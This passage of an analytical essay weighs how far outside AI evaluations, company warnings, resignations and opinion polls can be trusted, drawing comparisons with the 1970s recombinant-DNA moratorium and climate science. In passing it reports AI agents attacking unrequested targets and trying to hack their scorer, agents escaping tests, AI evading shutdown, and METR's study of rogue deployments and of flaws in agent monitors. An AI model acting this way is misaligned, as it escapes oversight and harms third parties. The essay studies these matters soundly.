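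In August 2026 members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain systems. Its web page still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The centre is charged with promoting American technology, so it has an obvious motive to find fault with a Chinese competitor, though the assessment may still be accurate. Criticism of an American model would be better evidence that the centre reports what it finds.

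The White House has also kept its rules for testing secret. It finalised a voluntary framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two reached after a lawsuit. On 29 September company leaders agreed at the White House to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). The administration has not explained how it will check that they follow through. If a company announces that its model passed under this framework, outsiders will not know what passing required.

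### Why it matters who may publish

Even an honest evaluator's results can mislead the public if the company chooses which ones to release. Suppose an evaluator, like the hypothetical strict regulator described earlier, passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If the company publishes every result, a pass lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%, as in that example.

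Now suppose that the company goes to five such evaluators, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only one pass. The chance that a dangerous model gets at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

while a safe model is almost certain to get one. The published pass should then lower the chance of danger only to about 7%. Readers who don't know about the other four evaluations will settle on 2.4%. Evaluators could prevent this by announcing every evaluation before it starts, or by refusing any work whose results they can't publish.

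Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, METR tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The same was true of its tests of Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* therefore asks people not to call this work an audit. METR's terms have since improved, but it still holds a lot of confidential material, which it sorts into six levels of secrecy, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

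### What METR saw inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an unusually detailed outside evaluation. It examines whether AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks largely by themselves) could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR was especially concerned with "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside the company's control.

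Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models that they were using internally. METR could read each model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR also reviewed non-public evidence on how the companies control their agents, and surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. It then considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

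METR concluded that the agents plausibly had what they needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would withstand serious efforts to stop it. The reassuring part of this conclusion is more credible from METR than it would be from a company. Several of METR's donors give money because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so METR has little to gain from playing down the danger. The same donors are a reason to look harder at the finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment. The reassurance is also short-lived, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

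METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they could not edit the findings. Readers therefore get METR's own conclusions but may not see the evidence that best supports or undermines them.

METR could test the models directly, but much of what it learned about the companies' safeguards depended on what they chose to show it. In an earlier review, in 2025, Anthropic asked METR to assess its report on the risk that its models, including Claude Opus 4, might sabotage the company's work. There too, METR had to assume for many claims that Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

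Anthropic could cite METR's outside review in support of its report. But METR published the review in October 2025, five months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so it could not have affected the release. The 2026 report covered agents that the companies were already using, and it did not require them to change anything. Both evaluations gave outsiders better information about risks that the companies had already decided to take.

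### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now check. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Paul Christiano left OpenAI some years before he led safety work at the American institute. People move the other way too. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

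These careers give evaluators knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. They may also create the knowledge bias that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken described, since someone who learned to test models at OpenAI may share OpenAI's assumptions about which tests matter. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to embarrass it. This incentive is probably strongest in government, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute pays less than the private sector. But some people leave AI companies because they think the companies are careless, and they may judge them more harshly than someone who never worked there.

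None of this shows that any evaluator has softened a finding. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have tested would reduce the temptation to do so, but would make recruitment harder. METR's policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

Evaluators also have ties to each other. The British institute helps fund METR and works with it as a partner. If the two reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

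### Audits, standards and three American bills

Britain is trying to build an industry of private firms that check AI systems. A 2025 government plan included an £11 million fund for new checking technology and an estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help set the requirements for these firms. They want the UK Accreditation Service, which approves testing laboratories, to certify the firms that meet those requirements. In the United States, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies.

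Certification would help buyers tell a competent auditor from a bad one, but it would not by itself make auditors independent. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who fails too many models may lose customers. Shared methods create another weakness. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry standard. This would make results easier to compare, but a flaw in the software could distort every user's results, and a model that recognises one evaluator's tests might recognise everyone's.

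Members of the US Congress have put forward three proposals that would replace voluntary access with legal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would change about outside checks |
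|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Creates a regulator that can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company that refused the regulator access could not release its model, so the regulator would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. The FRONTIER Act would also give the regulator real power, but without binding standards, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the regulator had good reasons for blocking or allowing a model.

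Evaluators working inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see problems that never appear in a document prepared for visitors. But they would work alongside the people they were checking every day and might come to share their views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, limits how long they stay at one site for this reason. The evaluators would still be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked their own company's work, because they would work for the government.

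A weakness of all three proposals is that they would place a regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. The regulator could face the same pressures as CAISI unless Congress protected its budget, its leaders and its right to publish.

### Whom Americans want to decide

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey that asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop such AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 adults, interviewed online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They answered separately for AI as capable as skilled human experts and for AI far more capable than any human. For both, the three most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific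 organisations, and the technology companies developing AI came fourth.

The institute's position is a reason to examine the survey carefully. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of both benefits and risks, which may have made advanced AI seem more imminent or alarming. But Anthropic's survey, described earlier, also found far more trust in independent experts than in AI companies. The two sponsors have different stakes, so a sponsor's bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

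Only the respondents who knew least about what AI can already do put technology companies first. The test of knowledge may exaggerate this pattern, which seems to support the companies' critics. Respondents got credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knew these facts had a specific reason to want outsiders in charge, whatever else they knew about AI.

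About one in five respondents, and about one in four of the most knowledgeable, would not trust anyone for guidance on AI safety. Those who did trust someone tended to name university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. METR and university scientists may therefore start with more credibility than a government agency or a company, though few people could say how METR gets its access.

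### Whether only insiders can judge

One argument for leaving safety decisions to AI companies is that their staff know the models far better than outsiders do. Staff have watched a model through months of training, can look up how engineers fixed an earlier fault, and know which systems the model can reach. An outsider with a few weeks and a limited budget may not know what to ask for. On this view, outsiders would make safety decisions more independently but less well.

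The objection is right about access but weaker about skill. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both companies employ many capable engineers, yet outsiders still found new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for letting them in, but if the companies had refused, nobody outside could have known these vulnerabilities existed.

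Companies decide how much outsiders can see, so they can't fairly use outsiders' ignorance as an argument against outside checks. But their caution is legitimate, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model or its security arrangements increases the risk of leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can address this concern with better security, and governments already trust outside inspectors with secrets about nuclear plants and weapons.

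Insiders and outsiders can also do different parts of the job. A company's engineers are usually the best people to explain how a model works and suggest where it might fail, but they are badly placed to decide alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because their employer earns money from the release and other people bear much of the risk. To make that decision well, an outside body needs enough skilled staff to test the most important claims, the right to see the records behind them, and the power to delay a release until its questions are answered. It doesn't need to repeat all of the engineers' work.

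## When the builders of a technology warn about it

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, so a company's own staff are often the first to know that something is wrong. Sometimes they or the company's leaders warn the public. Such a warning ought to be easy to believe because it seems to go against their interest. Leaders of AI companies have warned about their technology several times since 2019, but critics have often accused them of advertising it. Hardly anyone made that accusation against the biologists who warned about their own experiments in 1974.

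### How biologists paused their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories could now make this combined DNA, which biologists call recombinant DNA.

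In July 1974, Berg, Boyer, Cohen and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signers admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that worthwhile research would suffer. As far as anyone knows, biologists kept to the moratorium.

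In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. For riskier work, researchers would use more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

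The moratorium made the warning more credible, because the scientists who signed the letter would have been unlikely to agree to it if they did not believe their own claim. A scientist can lose a discovery through a delay of a few months, and the signers were among those best placed to make the discoveries. They also specified exactly which experiments the moratorium covered, so colleagues could see whether they kept their word.

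The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, though. All the laboratories stopped together, so none lost ground to a rival, and the full pause lasted only seven months. The biologists had commercial interests too. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. Many biologists also hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from regulating them.

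Senator Edward Kennedy thought the scientists had decided too much by themselves. In a 1975 speech he said, "They were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The organisers had limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and changes to human genes. Journalists attended, but people who lived near the laboratories had no say.

In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the work and appointed a board of eight residents to review it, including a nurse and a structural engineer. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions. This conclusion was close to the scientists' own, so the biologists might have lost little by consulting laypeople earlier.

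Nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA, and the government relaxed its rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. But Berg and his colleagues had asked for time to find out whether the experiments were dangerous, without claiming to know that they were. That request was reasonable whatever the answer turned out to be.

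### Two suspicions about a warning from an AI company

An AI company's warning may go against its own interests, since it could frighten away customers and bring on regulation. It may also be a sales pitch, because a technology that could kill everyone must be powerful. In the invented example used earlier, the warning raises a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 31% under the first interpretation, but only to 13% under the second.

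A warning can also be a bid for favourable rules. A government that fears human extinction is more likely to require licences and audits, which a large company can afford and a start-up can't.

These motives should lead to different behaviour. A company that only wanted to sell its products would warn about distant future systems, describe its current products as safe, and resist any rule that cost it money. One that wanted protection from competitors would support binding rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. A company that believed its own warning should sometimes accept a rule or a delay that hurts it.

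### From GPT-2 to the 2023 statement on extinction

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy, built with about $50,000 of computing.

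OpenAI lost little by delaying the release, because it had no product to sell. The delay also drew attention at a useful time, since a month after the announcement OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. But OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment from the start, and outside researchers used the nine months to study how people might misuse the model. The misuse OpenAI feared did become common once much better models arrived, so the warning seems to have been early rather than baseless. Still, anyone who remembers only that GPT-2 proved harmless has a reason to discount the next warning.

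In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed it, although he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. None of the leading companies announced a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though signing committed them to no specific action. Two weeks earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Critics saw this proposal as a way to keep out smaller competitors. *Time* later reported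 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act that would have applied to its own systems.

This record fits the two suspicious interpretations better than the generous one, at least for OpenAI. But commercial motives don't explain why Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field, signed the statement. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Altman had also written in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI didn't launch until ten months later, so his warning is unlikely to have been an advertisement for the company.

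### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Amodei rejected the 2023 pause letter as premature, but on 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down together. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises his reasons for changing his mind. AI systems were now helping to build their successors, including at Anthropic. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program scoring them.

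Amodei's plan has three steps, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The companies would then coordinate with each other and with democratic governments, and those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Vonk points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026) that only the step on evaluators was a commitment, while the other two were requests to everyone else.

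The commitment addresses a weakness in outside checks. METR had complained that it often had to take Anthropic's word for what happened inside the company. Amodei conceded the same problem in his essay, writing of Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Letting in evaluators with their own badges carries some risk for the company, because they could find things that Anthropic would rather leave out, but it doesn't delay any model.

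OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. A few days before the essay appeared, the company had also called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop. Altman then supported pacing, which he said would have significant costs. He said it didn't mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't check this promise because they don't know how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

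Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Musk also endorsed Amodei's call. His support is weak evidence of what he will do, since he signed the 2023 letter while building a competitor. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Each company would lose less in a coordinated pause than by pausing alone, as was true for the biologists. Amodei's plan is therefore consistent with the reason Anthropic gave in February 2026 for dropping its earlier safety promise, that one company shouldn't stop while others race ahead. But because the pause depends on other companies joining, it may never happen. In 1974 a few dozen laboratories could stop because a letter asked them to, but AI companies have investors to satisfy, and Zuckerberg's refusal alone gives the others a reason to keep going.

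### Whether talk of extinction sells AI

Some critics accept that the warnings are sincere and still call them advertising. In a commentary for *Fortune*, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that AI companies have spent so much money that they need investors to believe in an immensely powerful product. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering going public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio writes that AI capable of wiping out civilisation could surely handle routine work such as email. He also points out that the dire warnings of 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In his view, the warnings help sell AI whether or not the people who issue them intend it.

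Serazio explains why a warning might be useful to a company, but he doesn't show that investors or customers respond to one. Investment may have grown after 2023 because the models improved. His own research even suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to reach consumers. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If companies thought that warnings of extinction attracted customers, they would presumably use them in their advertisements.

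Zuckerberg's position also counts against Serazio's argument, since Meta needs investors' confidence too and has chosen optimism. Warnings may suit Anthropic better, because it has long presented itself as the responsible AI company. But they are at least a risky way to sell AI, because they can leave people wanting development to stop. In a mid-September poll for *Politico*, 48% of Americans said that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause its development.

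The same poll asked why AI leaders say the technology could kill humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of respondents thought the leaders genuinely believed it, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem powerful or important.

However, a listener who completely rejects Serazio's argument and believes the founders are sincere can still doubt their judgement. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely than others to start AI companies, so the founders may overestimate its dangers for the same reason that they overestimate its benefits.

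### What different acts cost

Anyone can talk about extinction without losing anything, so listeners learn more from what a speaker is prepared to give up. The acts in this table run roughly from the smallest sacrifice to the largest.

| Act | Example | Cost | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Signing the 2023 statement | Almost none | Publicity, or wanting to look responsible |
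| Support for binding rules | OpenAI's call for mandatory national requirements | Little until a law passes, then perhaps a lot | Burdening competitors, or avoiding stricter rules |
| Delaying a product | Anthropic holding back its first Claude model in 2022 | Sales and market share | The product may not be ready |
| Resigning | Employees who leave and speak out | Salary, shares and future jobs in the industry | A quarrel, a better offer, or fame |

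A developer's support for binding rules is most informative when a particular bill is about to pass. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2026, OpenAI supported national rules, which will constrain it only if Congress passes them.

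Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude in 2022 may be the most expensive an AI company has made so far. It finished training a version that summer but held it back, citing the need for more safety testing and its wish not to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and captured most of the market. Anthropic couldn't have known how much the delay would cost, though, and it is still unclear how well its own chatbot would have done.

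Even a ruinous sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the researchers at a company would believe in a serious danger if it were real, and 30% would believe in it even if it were not. A listener who becomes certain that a typical researcher there is sincere should double the odds of danger, which raises a 10% chance to about 18%. A bigger sacrifice can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the researcher's judgement. Only evidence that others can examine would reduce that doubt.

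### People who left, and people who stayed

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Similar departures had attracted little attention, but this one made headlines, partly because of a run of reports about AI agents escaping from their tests.

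Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, doubted how much Coxon knew. Coxon seemed to have been at Anthropic for only a few months, and in interviews he offered little evidence of what he had seen there. Coxon also said that nothing ever leaked from Anthropic, which was wrong. Shultz distrusts Anthropic's leaders too, so he had no wish to protect them. His criticism weakens Coxon's claim that the company was careless, but it gives no reason to doubt Coxon's sincerity.

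One departure is also weak evidence because people who leave in protest select themselves. Imagine a company with 3,000 employees, each of whom has a one in a thousand chance of quitting with a public warning in any year, even if nothing is wrong. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Listeners should therefore expect an occasional resignation from a well-run company. Ten in a year would be surprising, since the chance of that many at such a company is only about one in a thousand.

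Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, confirmed Coxon's claim that staff believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. His statement is more useful than most warnings because he gave a number, admitted a specific gap and could be contradicted by colleagues. It does not support Coxon on whether Anthropic was behaving responsibly.

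By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson knew how his team had prepared the system cards, so his departure bears more directly on the cards' reliability than Coxon's does. But readers can't tell from the word "broken" which statements in the system cards to doubt.

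When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected his refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. Kokotajlo kept his, but he didn't know he would when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence that his warnings were sincere.

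On 8 October 2026 Bengio urged staff who cared about safety to leave the leading companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving would make their warnings more credible, and companies that lost enough of them might find it harder to build new models. But the companies would also lose the employees most likely to find a dangerous fault and insist on publishing it. Those who remained would be less worried on average. They could then honestly report that nobody at the company saw much danger, and outsiders would have to remember that the more worried employees had left.

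Staying at a company is poor evidence that an employee doesn't believe its technology is dangerous, because she may reasonably think she can do more good inside. But her salary gives her a motive to believe this, and she may not be able to tell how much it has influenced her.

### What Americans thought after the warnings

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, asked American adults about the danger of AI and the people warning of it.

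| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Future AI threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Setting national guardrails for AI | 74% very important, 17% somewhat important, 7% not important |
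| AI's effect on their daily lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Which worries them more | 52% people using AI to harm humanity, 33% AI agents acting on their own |
| What US companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |

In total, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% held both views. These people may have believed the leaders' warnings despite distrusting the leaders, as listeners do when a speaker seems to argue against his own interest. They may equally have become concerned without listening to the leaders. Either way, people who see a danger and don't trust the companies to deal with it have reason to support independent standards.

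### Why the polls don't show that the warnings worked

Landymore concluded from the *Politico* poll that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". But a poll taken after a warning can't show what people would have thought without it. The agents' attack on Hugging Face may have alarmed the public and the leaders independently.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53%. Opinion had therefore worsened before the September warnings and did not worsen after them. The warnings may have had more effect on views about human survival than on views about daily life. But 80% of adults in the March poll were already very or somewhat concerned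 about AI in general, as Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports.

Distrust of the companies and the wish to slow them down are older still. A memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) cites an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 72% wanted AI development to slow down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful to rapid development. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, after the warnings, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026). An earlier YouGov poll, reported by Dataconomy, had put the figure at 71%. These differences between pollsters are too small and too irregular to show that the warnings moved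 opinion in either direction.

Wording makes a much bigger difference. Some pollsters asked about AI alone, but in August 2025 YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and more than three times as many chose nuclear war as chose AI.

| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
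| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The risk is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The three mid-September figures come from the same people answering the same question in the *Politico* poll. A journalist could honestly report either that one American in six expected AI to destroy humanity or that nearly two in three saw a real risk of it. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher still, but it doesn't mean that 73% think extinction is likely, because someone who puts the chance at 2% may still be very concerned.

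Support for stopping development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. In the *Politico* poll, where the choice was between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, only 30% chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

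An experiment could show whether the leaders' warnings changed anyone's mind. Researchers would give several groups the same warning, attributing it to a company's chief executive in one group, a former employee in another and a professor in a third, and compare their responses with those of a group that saw no warning. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that news about AI catastrophe can raise concern slightly, but they varied the topic of the news rather than the source of the warning.

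### Believing in the danger without acting on it

People can also believe a warning without making it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority, so most of the 6% must have chosen it for other reasons, such as jobs.

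The magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter who was allowed to name only two issues might leave out AI because she can't pay her rent, or because she doesn't think any politician could prevent the danger. Some people may also have called extinction likely without thinking about it much, since answering a pollster takes as little effort as signing an open letter.

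Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. The poll was taken before the September warnings, so AI may have become a higher priority since then. If it hasn't, a member of Congress risks little by ignoring the 86% who support independent safety standards, because few of them will choose a candidate based on the issue.

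## Expert disagreement and political division

When one AI researcher warns of extinction, a journalist can easily find another, equally qualified, who thinks the danger is exaggerated. People who can't check either claim don't know whom to follow. If the question becomes partisan, the choice gets much easier because they can follow their own side. Expert disagreement and partisan division often occur together, but either can exist without the other.

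Suppose that two independent bodies, with the invented error rates used earlier, examine a product that a listener thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. One warns, which multiplies the odds of danger by 8, and the other reassures, which multiplies them by 0.22. A listener who counts both multiplies the odds by

8 × 0.22 ≈ 1.8,

and the chance of danger rises to about 16%. It rises because these bodies miss a real danger more often than they raise a false alarm. Experts who disagree can therefore still be informative. Now suppose that two neighbours each count only the body their own party favours. One of them ends up at 47% and the other at 2.4%, after hearing the same two statements.

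### Why agreement among climate scientists didn't settle the argument

Between 1997 and 2008, Democrats and Republicans divided over global warming even though climate scientists largely agreed that people were causing it. In 1997 about half of the supporters of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. John Cook and colleagues (2013) reviewed 11,944 abstracts of climate papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two-thirds took no position on whether people were causing the warming, and 97% of the rest said that they were.

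Some politicians had a reason to make the experts look divided. In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Cigarette makers had used the same strategy for decades. It works on people who would follow the experts if they knew the experts' views, so the obvious remedy is to publicize those views.

In a study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) had some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants' estimates of how many scientists agree rose by about half a standard deviation. Their own belief in climate change and their worry about it rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and their support for public action did not measurably change. The message had larger effects on people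 on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists, mainly because they had underestimated the agreement by more.

Correcting people's mistakes about what scientists think is therefore fairly easy, but it changes their own views only slightly. One reason may be that people disagree about who counts as an expert. Kahan and colleagues (2011) showed Americans a fictional scientist with impressive credentials and varied only his position on climate change. People who favoured hierarchy and free markets mostly accepted him as an expert when he called the danger small, but far fewer did when he called it large. People who favoured equality and collective action showed the reverse pattern. In a 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed most about climate change among the people best at science and arithmetic, which is more evidence against the deficit model.

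### Stolen emails and scientists who take sides

In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one email from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Critics took this as a confession that global warming was fake. The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had used thermometer readings for the later years of a graph.

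An independent review led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, concluded in 2010 that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. But it called the graph misleading because Jones had not explained what he had done. It also found that the scientists had consistently failed to be open with outsiders who asked for data, and this secrecy made the emails look worse.

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared surveys of Americans from before and after the release of the emails. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in November 2008 to 57% in January 2010, then rose to 61% by June. A deep recession and a cold winter probably contributed to the fall. Trust in scientists fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. The emails seem to have confirmed a suspicion that many of these people already had.

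Scientists who advocate a policy may face the same suspicion, depending on the policy. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Some versions only reported a finding, while others urged a particular policy. Urging limits on emissions from coal plants did not significantly lower his credibility, but urging more nuclear power stations did. Participants saw only one post from a scientist they didn't know, so the result may not hold for someone who campaigns for years.

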